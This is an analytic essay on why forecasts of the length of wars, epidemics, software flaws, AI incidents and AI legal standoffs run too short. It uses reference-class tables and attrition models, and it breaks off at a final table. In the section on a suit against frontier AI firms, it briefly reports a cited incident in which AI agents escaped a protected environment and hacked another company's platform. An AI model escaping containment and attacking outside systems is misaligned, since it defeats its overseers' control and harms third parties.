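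Outsiders rarely have evidence that the attacker lacks, though. In early 2022 American officials and Russian planners could both see the size of the two armies and how quickly the Afghan government had collapsed the previous summer. If the same evidence misled them both, selection alone could explain why outsiders also expected Kyiv to fall quickly. Their forecasts are therefore weaker evidence against the selection effect than they seem. The same is true of the earlier American forecasts that Germany would beat the Soviet Union within months.

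Defenders are an imperfect comparison too, because most of them can choose whether to fight. Czechoslovakia let German troops march in without a fight in March 1939, and Denmark gave up within hours in April 1940. Governments that expect to be crushed often yield, so those that resist are unusually hopeful about their chances. Selection may therefore explain why overconfidence recurs among defenders as well as attackers, as RSIS observes. A hopeful defender does not necessarily expect a short war, however, since some defenders fight because they expect to outlast the invader.

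The clearest evidence of bias comes from people who are not choosing a war. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found that NATO officials were overconfident about statements that no government had selected for being encouraging, so selection cannot explain the result. The officials also had strong professional reasons to be accurate. But overconfidence alone does not make forecasts too short, so the study does not show how much of the error in war forecasts comes from bias.

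Forecasts made during a war may be the most practical way to test whether predictions are too short only because optimists start wars. Even if a low estimate led to the attack, a new one based on several months of battle should be much closer to the truth. Yet in June 2026, more than three months into the war on Iran, Trump was still predicting that it would end within days or weeks. The tendency of optimists to start wars cannot explain those forecasts, although a weaker form of the same selection might, because continuing a war is also a choice. A president who expected only two more weeks of fighting had little reason to accept terms he might have settled for if he had expected six more months.

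## Emergencies without an opponent, from epidemics to AI failures

If officials also underestimate how long epidemics and software failures last, some explanations for short war forecasts cannot account for the error. No government starts such an emergency because a low estimate made it look attractive, and no enemy has to agree, or be trusted to keep a promise, before it can end. Skewed durations, the planning fallacy, wishful thinking and political promises can all still make forecasts too short, since most emergencies have a response plan, an official in charge and a public that wants to know when the emergency will end.

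Weaker versions of the two missing causes remain. An emergency with no enemy may still last until thousands of people have acted, such as the owners of servers that need a patch. There is also a selection effect, because people mostly use the word "emergency" for problems that have already got out of hand. Lists of emergencies rarely include an outbreak that doctors stopped within a week.

### The Covid-19 timelines

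The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020 and ended it on 5 May 2023, after 1,191 days. The best-known official timelines from March 2020 were far shorter. On 16 March the White House published its "15 Days to Slow the Spread" guidelines. The 15 days referred only to the guidelines, and Trump said the same day that the outbreak might last until July or August. On 24 March he said he would love to have the country open by Easter, 19 days away. Five days later he extended the guidelines to the end of April and called the Easter date an aspiration.

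In Britain, Prime Minister Boris Johnson said on 19 March 2020 that the country could "turn the tide" within twelve weeks. Twelve weeks later, daily Covid deaths had fallen to a small fraction of their April peak, but a second wave that winter killed more people than the first. Like Rumsfeld's five months for Iraq, Johnson's forecast was right about the first stage but misleading about how long the whole emergency would last.

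Outside forecasters disagreed. On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London warned that restrictions might have to continue for 18 months or more, until a vaccine was available. England lifted most of its legal limits on social contact 16 months later, in July 2021. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington was much too hopeful. On 8 April it forecast about 60,000 American deaths by early August, but the toll passed that number before the end of April. The institute had fitted a bell-shaped curve to the deaths, and so assumed that the epidemic would fade about as fast as it grew.

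The institute had no election to win, so motives cannot explain its error. But the gap between Ferguson's 18 months and Trump's Easter suggests that they explain some of the politicians' optimism. (Even the pessimists were wrong in places. Ferguson's team expected to wait 18 months for a vaccine, and Britain gave its first dose after less than nine.)

### Recovery from financial crises

In a 2014 paper, *Recovery from Financial Crises*, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff measured how long income per person took to regain its earlier level after 100 banking crises. The median was about 6.5 years and the mean about eight. More than four in ten of the economies had a second downturn before recovering, so a government that announced a recovery after the first good year would often have done so too early.

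The mean recovery time is only about 1.2 times the median, compared with almost three times for wars between states. Recovery times are therefore less skewed, so a few extreme cases cannot explain why forecasts of recovery within two years are too short.

Reinhart and Rogoff's list consists of severe crises, which makes the typical recovery look slow. The economists Michael Bordo and Joseph Haubrich found that rapid growth usually followed American recessions with financial crises. Both results can be true because Bordo and Haubrich measured the speed of growth from the recession's low point, and an economy that has shrunk a great deal can grow quickly for years before it regains its old peak.

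Greece is a well-known case of a recovery forecast that failed. In May 2010 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the Greek economy to grow again in 2012, but it shrank by about 7%. The IMF's 2013 review reported that output had fallen by 17% between 2009 and 2012, compared with a forecast fall of 5.5%. Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, and Daniel Leigh attributed such forecast errors in Europe partly to underestimating the damage from spending cuts and tax rises. For every additional 1% of GDP in planned cuts and tax rises, growth was about one percentage point lower than forecast.

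The IMF had a reason to be optimistic about Greece, since its rules discouraged lending to a country that could not repay. A wider study suggests that forecasters are optimistic about recessions more generally. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani compared forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 with what happened, and found that forecasters underestimated how bad a recession would be until the recession year was almost over. Private forecasters, who had no loans to justify, made nearly the same forecasts as official ones.

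### Emergencies that outlast their cause

A legal state of emergency can continue long after the event that prompted it. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and used it to freeze Iranian assets. Iran released the hostages after 444 days. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and every president since Carter has renewed this one. It was still in force 46 years later, when American aircraft began bombing Iran in February 2026.

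A president who let the emergency lapse would lose the legal basis for sanctions and gain very little. Officials also prolong emergencies for fear of blame, since they will be blamed for ending one just before another attack but usually not for keeping one in force a year too long. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French government declared a state of emergency for twelve days, and parliament then extended it. On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande said that it would end on 26 July. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency again. It ended in November 2017, after parliament had written some of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

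Forecasts of how long legal emergencies will last fail because the person who can end the emergency often has no reason to do so, which has little to do with how well forecasters judge the danger. Congress sometimes steps in, as in April 2023, when it ended the American national emergency over Covid-19 about a month before the administration had planned to.

### The Kuwaiti oil fires and SARS

In February 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Early estimates of the time needed to put them out ranged from two to five years. Crews capped the last well on 6 November, a little over eight months after the war ended. The work was hard but repetitive, so crews got faster with practice, and more teams arrived to work on other wells at the same time. An estimate based on the pace of the first few weeks would have been far too long.

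Doctors contained SARS, a deadly lung disease, sooner than many feared. The WHO issued a global alert in March 2003 and announced in July that the last known chain of transmission had been broken. Patients with SARS were most infectious after they fell ill, so hospitals could stop the spread by isolating them, whereas Covid-19 could spread before people had symptoms.

Both emergencies ended early because a known remedy worked on every case, and the people who had to apply it were organised and motivated.

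### Detection, containment, repair and aftermath

An emergency has up to four phases. Detection runs from the start of the problem until someone responsible knows about it. Containment runs until the harm stops spreading, and repair until most people have normal service again. The aftermath is what remains, such as unrepaired machines, debts, lawsuits and lasting illness. The phases can overlap, and an emergency can return to an earlier one, as Covid-19 did with each new wave.

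In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company contained the problem by withdrawing the update after 78 minutes, but repairs took about ten days because people had to restart many of the machines by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and sued CrowdStrike that October. A forecast that the problem would be under control within two hours would have been correct, but passengers could not have used it to judge how long the disruption would last.

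Public forecasts usually cover containment, because officials control that phase most directly and the public asks about it first. Johnson's twelve weeks and the White House's fifteen days were both about containing the virus. But much of the harm comes later. Of the Americans who died of Covid-19 before the WHO ended its emergency, about 95% died after April 2020, when the White House guidelines expired. Reinhart and Rogoff likewise attributed a significant part of the cost of banking crises to the slow recovery. An explosion is an exception, because it does most of its damage in the first second.

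### The Log4j flaw and the PHP flaws

Log4j is a free program that thousands of other programs use to record what they are doing. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported a flaw that let an attacker take over a computer by getting it to record a particular line of text. The flaw dated from 2013, so it took eight years to detect. The volunteers who maintain Log4j published a fix about two weeks after the report, and two more over the next eight days because the first was incomplete.

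The American government's inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (July 2022), called the flaw endemic and expected unpatched copies to remain in use for years, "perhaps a decade or longer". This is a rare official forecast of a long period, though it was about the aftermath, not containment. According to iTnews' *Log4j vulnerabilities remain 'endemic', says US DHS*, one federal department reportedly spent 33,000 hours responding, which is about 18 years of work for one person. Yet The Washington Times (2022) reported that the devastating attacks experts had predicted had not happened.

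The board's forecast looks sound so far. SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* reported that 40% of Log4j downloads in 2022 were of vulnerable versions, and that 13% of installations were still vulnerable almost three years after the flaw's discovery. If the share had kept falling at that rate, it would have been about 7% a year later. But Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* found that it was still roughly 13% of nearly 300 million downloads in 2025, or about 40 million. These figures mix downloads with installations, and automated systems that fetch the same old version every night may inflate the download figures. Still, the pattern resembles the example of quick and slow wars, because careful owners patched early and left a group that may never patch.

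The October 2026 flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites, began in a similar way. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found the first signs of one flaw in 2024 while fixing something else. The security team considered several remedies, but each would have broken existing software, opened a new weakness or required changes to many extensions written by other people. The team worked by consensus, knew of no practical attack and was short of time, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

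On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began an audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme. Twelve days later a Calif researcher reported that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. The fix then became the PHP team's top priority and took 71 days. The team planned to publish it on 22 October, but released it a day early because details leaked on 20 October. After more than a year in which it had met none of the dates it set, the team met its date for the final stage.

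Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the patch, and mass activity followed the patch (Arghire 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). On 21 October companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline (Greig 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*), a form of containment that gave time for repairs.

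The worst forecasts did not come true. By 26 October researchers in Delft had counted more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses, but nobody had reported mass break-ins, and two security companies had retreated from earlier warnings (*SC Media UK's PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). The successful attacks were narrower. One group studied Palo Alto Networks' firewall software in advance and took over 24 firewalls and a management server, according to The Hacker News' *Everything Is a Web Application, Including Your Firewall* (2026). Those firewalls ran versions of PHP that the project no longer supported. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that more than 22.6 million exposed systems might be vulnerable.

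The repair was not finished by December. On 26 October, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a further flaw that would get no emergency patch. A month after the first patch, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same route of attack. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix, so anyone running them has to upgrade, find an unofficial patch or stay exposed.

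By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known victims is weak evidence that it had, because the flaws were hard to exploit reliably on ordinary servers, which was partly luck, and the rush to patch and disconnect probably prevented some attacks. The fears were about damage in the first weeks. One expert also predicted a very long tail lasting many months, and that prediction is still on course.

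### When an AI model fails

AI helped to uncover the PHP emergency, but an AI model can also be the thing that fails. Public lists such as the AI Incident Database date incidents but do not record when they ended, so figures for how long they lasted have to come from companies' own accounts and press reports.

| Incident | Fault began | Contained | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT showed some users other people's chat titles and payment details | 20 March 2023 | Same day | About 9 hours |
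| Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages | 7 July 2025 | 8 July 2025 | 16 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o model flattered users excessively | 25 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 4 days |
| Grok made sexualised images of real people on request | Late December 2025 | Mid-January 2026 | Over two weeks |
| Anthropic's Claude gave worse answers because some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 16 September 2025 | 42 days |

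The median is four days. In two of the cases, detection took up much of the time, because a faulty model usually keeps answering. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update had looked good, although some testers felt that something was slightly off. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first complaints from the usual variation in users' reports. Once OpenAI decided to withdraw its update, the withdrawal took about 24 hours.

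Companies can often contain a fault within a day by restoring the previous version, but repair takes longer if they want to keep the new feature. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people after it drew historical figures, such as German soldiers of the 1940s, with an implausible mix of races. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI division, said a few days later that he hoped to have the feature back within "the next couple of weeks, few weeks". Google began to restore it on 28 August, 188 days after the pause. There was no enemy to negotiate with, and Hassabis had every reason to expect critics to check the date, so his forecast fits the planning fallacy better than strategic understatement. However, nobody outside Google knows what its engineers had told him.

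In a forced withdrawal, a regulator can require containment before anybody has a plan for the repair, which reverses the usual sequence. South Korea's privacy regulator halted new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from 15 February 2025 until 28 April, 72 days later. The end depended on the regulator's approval, so a forced withdrawal is partly a standoff. It can also be incomplete. DeepSeek had published its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and no order could recall the copies people had already downloaded. If a model like that turned out to be dangerous, the aftermath would probably look like Log4j's.

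### A forecast for a leaking model

Suppose that on 1 March a company learns that its chat assistant sometimes includes private text from one user's conversation in its answers to another. Nobody yet knows the cause or when it began. The company needs to forecast how long each phase of the response will last, and reference-class forecasting gives a starting point.

| Phase | Median | 80% range | Source of the numbers |
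|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: how long the leak ran before 1 March | 3 days | 4 hours to 90 days | The five incidents above, less about a day for containment, with a wider range |
| Containment: switching off the faulty version | 1 day | 2 hours to 12 days | OpenAI's 24-hour withdrawal of its GPT-4o update; the 12 days Anthropic needed to roll out one fix everywhere; the lower end is a guess |
| Repair: full service with a tested fix | 32 days | 1 to 190 days | The median time to patch devices at the edge of a network, from Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches; ChatGPT in 2023; Gemini in 2024 |
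| Aftermath: from 1 March to the last fine or payment | 21 months | 6 months to 5½ years | Italy's fine on OpenAI in December 2024, after an inquiry that followed the 2023 leak; the Equifax breach of 2017, whose victims began to receive payments in December 2022; the lower end is a guess |

The detection range is wider than the spread of the five incidents because five cases are too few. If past and future incidents come from the same pool, the chance that the next one falls between the shortest and the longest of n past cases is (n − 1) / (n + 1). For five cases that is 4/6, or 67%, and reaching 80% would take nine cases. The five also leave out any leaks that companies have not noticed or not admitted, which probably last longer.

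Other security data show how long detection can take. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, reported that intruders it investigated in 2024 had gone unnoticed for a median of 11 days. IBM's 2025 survey of data breaches gives a mean of 181 days to identify a breach and another 60 to contain it. The samples differ, but a mean sixteen times the median suggests a very long tail. In *Field Notes*, MacDonald recorded 17 days of quiet probing before the makers of cPanel, a program for managing websites, disclosed a flaw in it in 2026. An assistant's users may notice a leak sooner than a company notices an intruder, which is why the median in the table is only three days.

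The repair estimate is the weakest. Verizon's figure is for customers installing a patch that already exists, while the company has to find the cause and write one. The Gemini case suggests that 32 days is optimistic if the fault lies in the model itself, and the ChatGPT case suggests it is much too long if the fault is an ordinary bug in the surrounding software. Engineers will probably know which it is within a few days, and the company should then replace the single forecast with a shorter or longer one.

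The medians for the first three phases add up to 36 days, but the three phases together would take longer than that more than half the time, because the length of each phase is right-skewed.

The company will probably announce on 2 March that it has stopped the leak, and this may be true. A user who reads "resolved" will think the emergency is over, but the forecast is for full service to return in early April and for the last legal decision to come near the end of the following year. The leaked text may do harm any time after that, since nobody can make the people who saw it forget it.

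### Whether AI will shorten emergencies

AI may shorten detection and repair. Calif's audit produced a working attack on PHP within twelve days, although people had known of the underlying problem since 2024 without finding a working attack. In IBM's 2025 survey, organisations that used AI and automation heavily for security got through a breach 80 days faster than those that did not, though they may also have had more money and better staff. A model that can write and test a fix overnight would remove much of the wait to repair a known fault.

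PHP's maintainers received far more reports of flaws as AI made research easier. Since July they had worked through more than 100 that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, and had published 15 confirmed flaws. AI helps them sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. Suppose a team can deal with 30 reports a month. If AI raises the number arriving from 25 to 40, the backlog grows by ten a month, and after a year a new genuine report waits four months behind 120 others.

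Attackers can also move faster. When researchers disclosed a flaw in the website software WordPress in July 2026, attack tools appeared within hours, according to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress*. That leaves owners less time to patch, whether or not AI wrote the tools. The PHP flaws are evidence against the most alarming version of this view, because the known damage was still small after six weeks, even though attackers had several days' head start and much of the industry was using AI to study the flaws.

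AI helps less with the slowest part, which is getting other people to install the fix. Suppose a flaw takes 12 days to find and 71 to fix, as PHP's did after the audit began, and the fix takes another 1,000 days to reach 90% of servers. Eliminating the first two stages would save only 83 of the 1,083 days, or less than 8%. AI agents that update servers without waiting for their owners could change this, but many owners will not want an agent to change a working system, and some have forgotten about their equipment.

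Perhaps the most likely result is that AI shortens typical emergencies but not the worst ones. Suppose nine of ten flaws take 30 days each to repair and the tenth, in abandoned equipment, takes 3,000. The median is 30 days and the mean is 327. If AI cuts the nine to three days each and leaves the tenth unchanged, the median falls to 3 days but the mean only to about 303. A forecaster used to three-day repairs would then underestimate the tenth by a factor of 1,000, up from 100 before.

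## Standoffs between governments and AI companies

Better AI could speed up the repair of a faulty program, but a standoff between a government and an AI company still ends only when the two sides agree, a court rules or one side gives in. This makes a standoff more like a war than an emergency, and forecasts of its length can be wrong for many of the same reasons as forecasts about wars.

### Why neither side gives way first

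In 1974 the British biologist John Maynard Smith published a model that economists now call the war of attrition. Two sides want the same prize, both lose something each day the contest lasts, and whoever stays longer wins. Maynard Smith was describing animals that threaten each other until one walks away, but the model also fits sieges, strikes and lawsuits.

Suppose winning is worth V to each side and each day costs each side c. A side that is torn between giving up today and waiting one more day must expect the two choices to be worth the same. Waiting costs c, and it wins V only if the opponent gives up that day. If h is the chance that the opponent does so, then h × V = c, or

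h = c / V.

When both sides behave this way, the chance that the dispute ends on any given day is about 2c / V, and its average length is V / (2c). With a prize V of $100 million and a cost c of $1 million a day, the average dispute lasts 50 days and the median dispute about 35. If the cost falls to $100,000 a day, the average rises to 500 days.

The model assumes that each side knows how much the other loses by waiting. In practice both sides hide their losses, because an opponent who thinks you can wait indefinitely has less reason to hold out. A company that says it can do without a government contract is trying to look patient, and so is an agency that signs up a rival supplier. Statements about how long a party can last are therefore poor evidence of how long the dispute will last.

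### Where the comparison with war fails

Standoffs over AI kill nobody directly, and most harm the two sides far less per day than a war does, so the model implies that they should last longer. The exceptions are standoffs in which a company cannot sell its product, or might collapse, while the dispute continues.

One side in a standoff can also comply in part, which makes waiting even easier. After the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the American chipmaker Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits. The government tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. Both sides got some of what they wanted each time, so neither had much reason to settle the underlying question.

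Courts, legislatures and elections also set dates, which armies rarely have. A date can end a dispute, but it can also give both sides a reason to hold out until it arrives. Dates can also be postponed. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued the start-up ROSS Intelligence in 2020 for copying its material to train a legal search tool. According to LawNext's *Trial postponed to allow appeal in Thomson Reuters lawsuit* (2025), the judge postponed the August 2024 trial just before it was due to start because he had decided that his earlier ruling "had not gone far enough", then postponed it again so that an appeals court could review his new ruling.

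### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest recent standoff between an American agency and an AI company concerns the terms on which the military may use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the dates from the court's opinion. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his department to require AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March his officials ordered its removal within 180 days.

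Those 180 days ran out on 2 September, with the dispute still in the courts. The department had relied on two separate legal designations, which led to two cases (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation on 27 August (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which Reuters described as a victory for the president and the Pentagon (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

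In theory, battles end wars by showing both sides which is stronger. These rulings gave each side a win, so both could remain hopeful. The two sides also face a commitment problem, since neither can easily prove how it will behave in a future emergency.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to step in, but the odds also depend on how many similar petitions it has rejected. A rehearing would add months.

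### Ten AI disputes

The table lists ten well-known disputes, with dates from court filings, official orders and the parties' announcements. No government was a party to four of them (the OpenAI board dispute and the three copyright cases), but they ended or will end in the same ways. The lengths of unfinished disputes are counted to 6 December 2026.

| Dispute | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
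| OpenAI's board and its chief executive, Sam Altman | 17 November 2023, board dismisses Altman | 22 November 2023, agreement on Altman's return | 5 days |
| Italy's block of ChatGPT | 30 March 2023, regulator's order | 28 April 2023, service restored | 29 days |
| South Korea's halt to DeepSeek downloads | 15 February 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 72 days |
| US ban on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | 9 April 2025, Nvidia told it needs a licence | 14 July 2025, Nvidia says licences are promised | 96 days |
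| European companies' campaign to pause the EU AI Act | 3 July 2025, open letter | 19 November 2025, Commission proposes a delay | 139 days |
| Authors v. Anthropic | 19 August 2024, suit | 5 September 2025, settlement terms filed | 382 days |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | 24 February 2026, ultimatum | Unfinished | 285 days so far |
| Authors' and publishers' suits against OpenAI | 28 June 2023, first suit | Unfinished | 1,257 days so far |
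| US controls on AI chips for China | 7 October 2022 | Unfinished | 1,521 days so far |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS | 6 May 2020, suit | Unfinished | 2,405 days so far |

Most of the short disputes were ones in which delay did serious harm. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave if the board did not bring Altman back, so each day of delay put the whole company at risk. OpenAI also lost the Italian market until it added a privacy notice, an age question and a form for objecting to the use of personal data. The Italian dispute lasted more than twenty months if it is counted up to the regulator's fine in December 2024.

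The European dispute shows that a refusal can be a poor guide to what will happen. The Commission, which had proposed the AI Act and helps enforce it, said on 4 July 2025 that there would be no pause. Less than five months later, it proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest.

The ROSS case is the longest. ROSS said in December 2020 that it was closing because of the cost of the case, yet the case continued even though ROSS no longer had a business to protect. On 29 September 2026, 2,337 days after Thomson Reuters sued, the Third Circuit appeals court held that ROSS's copying was not fair use. The appeal was "interlocutory", meaning that it came in the middle of the case, and the court affirmed only a partial judgment (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*). The rest still has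 to go back to the trial court.

### Why unfinished disputes matter

The six finished disputes lasted about 120 days on average, with a median of 84. Both figures are much too low, because the longer a dispute lasts, the more likely it is to be unfinished when the list is made and so left out of the calculation.

The other four disputes are unfinished, so, as with Fearon's unfinished civil wars, their lengths so far are minimums. The mean for all ten so far is 619 days, five times the figure for finished disputes, and the final mean must be higher. The median is at least 212 days, because five disputes ended within 139 days and the other five have lasted at least 285.

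Statisticians can also draw a survival curve that uses the unfinished cases. Each time a dispute ends, they divide the number that ended by the number known to have lasted that long, and reduce the estimated share still running by that fraction. After the first five endings, half of the ten disputes remain. The Pentagon dispute then drops out of the calculation, because it is only 285 days old and its final length is unknown. Four disputes reached day 382 and one of them ended that day, so the estimated share lasting longer than 382 days is three quarters of one half, or 37.5%. Using only finished disputes would put that share at zero.

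Other lists have the same gap. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Platkin firm joins the AI copyright lawsuits in representing newspapers* (2026) counted a June 2026 suit by 35 newspaper publishers as the 121st against AI companies. In May, Claims Journal (2026) noted that Anthropic had been the first major AI company to settle one of the copyright cases, for $1.5 billion. Treating that case's 382 days as the typical length would mean generalising from the quickest big case.

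The table is also biased in the opposite direction, toward long disputes, because it includes only those that made the news and leaves out complaints that a regulator and a company settle quietly in a couple of weeks. Ten cases this varied can show how much the treatment of unfinished disputes matters, but they are too few to predict how long another will last.

### Shutdowns, antitrust cases and sanctions

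Older kinds of standoff have larger reference classes. When the US Congress fails to pass a spending law, parts of the government lose the authority to spend money until the president and Congress agree. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Gaps* (2026) lists all 23 such gaps since the 1977 fiscal year. They lasted between 1 and 75 full days, with a median of 5 and a mean of 12. Half lasted between 2 and 16 days.

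The median total length of a funding gap rises quickly with the time it has already lasted. Among the 11 gaps that lasted longer than 5 days, the median was 16 days, and among the five that lasted longer than 16 days, it was 34. Someone who expects a shutdown to last 5 days should therefore expect it to last 16 once the fifth day has passed.

This record also gives some support to the war of attrition model. Until 1980, agencies mostly kept working during a funding gap, and the six gaps of that period lasted from 8 to 17 days. In 1980 and 1981, Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti issued opinions that required agencies to stop most of their work. The next nine gaps, up to 1990, each lasted three days or less. Politicians ended them sooner because gaps had become more disruptive, though many of these gaps also fell on weekends. This disruption cannot explain why later gaps were longer. The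 eight gaps since 1995 had a median of 18.5 days, and the three longest of all have come since 2018.

The next deadline is 11 December 2026, when current US government funding runs out. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reports that senators expect a stopgap law lasting into February or March. The White House has suggested 31 March. A stopgap would avoid a shutdown but leave the underlying dispute unsettled and set a new deadline.

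Antitrust cases are at the other extreme. Their durations in the table run from the government's suit to the settlement, the final judgment or the day the government dropped the case.

| Antitrust case | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | May 1998 | November 2002 | 4.5 years |
| Google (search) | October 2020 | September 2025 | 4.9 years |
| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025 | 4.9 years |
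| AT&T | November 1974 | January 1982 | 7.1 years |
| IBM | January 1969 | January 1982 | 13 years |

The median is 4.9 years, which understates how long the disputes last because both of the most recent cases went to appeal. The first big ruling may not end a case: a judge ordered Microsoft's break-up in June 2000, and an appeals court threw out the order a year later. These are famous cases, though, and companies settle most smaller ones much sooner.

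Sanctions are a closer parallel to the American chip controls. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott studied more than a hundred episodes in the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. Sanctions that achieved their aim lasted about three years on average, and those that failed lasted about eight. A government that studies only the successes will therefore expect sanctions to last less than half as long as the failures did. The failures include sanctions that were still in force when the book appeared, such as the embargo on Cuba, which entered its sixty-fifth year in February 2026.

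The US chip controls on China are already more than four years old. They may never end in the usual way, because their main purpose is to hold back China's AI industry, not to win a concession in exchange for lifting them. Predicting when they will end therefore depends mostly on predicting American policy.

### A forecast for the suit to halt frontier AI

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX entities. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by building systems they cannot control. It cites a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment and hacked another company's platform. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze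 new models* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they also want to bar AI systems from directing research into more capable ones.

The forecast's end date is the day the case is over for every defendant, by settlement, dismissal or judgment, with no appeal left. That date doesn't show whether AI development stops, because the case can end without a halt, and a judge can order a temporary halt years before the end.

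American lawsuits by private groups or local governments to stop or change something they considered harmful are a better reference class than ordinary civil cases or the antitrust cases. California's courts aim to finish every ordinary civil case within two years, but those cases are mostly about debts and car accidents. The antitrust cases are closer in scale, but the federal government brought them.

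| Suit | Filed | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activists against the outdoor release of gene-altered bacteria | September 1983 | February 1985 | 1.5 years |
| Two men who feared the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth | March 2008 | August 2010 | 2.4 years |
| Farmers and environmental groups against genetically modified alfalfa | February 2006 | June 2010 | 4.3 years |
| Young people against Montana's fossil-fuel policy | March 2020 | December 2024 | 4.8 years |
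| An activist against Nike's statements about its factories, under the same California law | April 1998 | September 2003 | 5.4 years |
| Young people against federal climate policy | August 2015 | March 2025 | 9.6 years |
| California counties and cities against makers of lead paint | March 2000 | July 2019 | 19.3 years |

A new case has roughly a (8 − k) / 8 chance of outlasting the kth shortest of the seven cases. The lower quartile for its length is therefore 2.4 years, the median 4.8 and the upper quartile 9.6.

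People remember these suits partly because they lasted, and have forgotten many that judges threw out within months. Early dismissal is a real possibility here, because a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property, and the nonprofits rely on having diverted resources from other work to meet that requirement. If a third of such suits end in their first year, spread evenly, and the seven cases describe the rest, a quarter of all suits end within nine months. The median is 2.4 years, the point that three quarters of the seven-case class outlast, since 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The same calculation gives an upper quartile of 5.4 years.

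The number of parties also lengthens the forecast. The seven defendants belong to five corporate groups, and the case is not over until the last group is out. A court ruling can remove all five at once, but a settlement needs each one's consent. If the five groups settle independently, each after the same average time, the last will take on average 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or 2.28, times as long as any one of them. If they all settle together, the factor is 1. Applying the midpoint, 1.64, only to settlements, which ended two of the seven cases, lengthens the forecast by about 18%, to a median of 2.8 years and an upper quartile of 6.4 years.

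A separate lawsuit is a further obstacle to a joint settlement. In September 2026 it accused four of the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Companies accused of colluding to slow down will be wary of signing a joint promise to do so.

If there has been no settlement or dismissal by 12 May 2027, the conditional median is the time at which half of the suits still open on that date have ended. On these assumptions, a sixth of such suits have ended by that date, leaving five sixths, and half of that is five twelfths. Solving 2/3 × C = 5/12 gives C = 5/8, which corresponds to 4.3 years, or 5.1 years after the adjustment for the number of parties.

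| When the forecast is made | One chance in four that it ends by | Even chance that it ends by | Three chances in four that it ends by |
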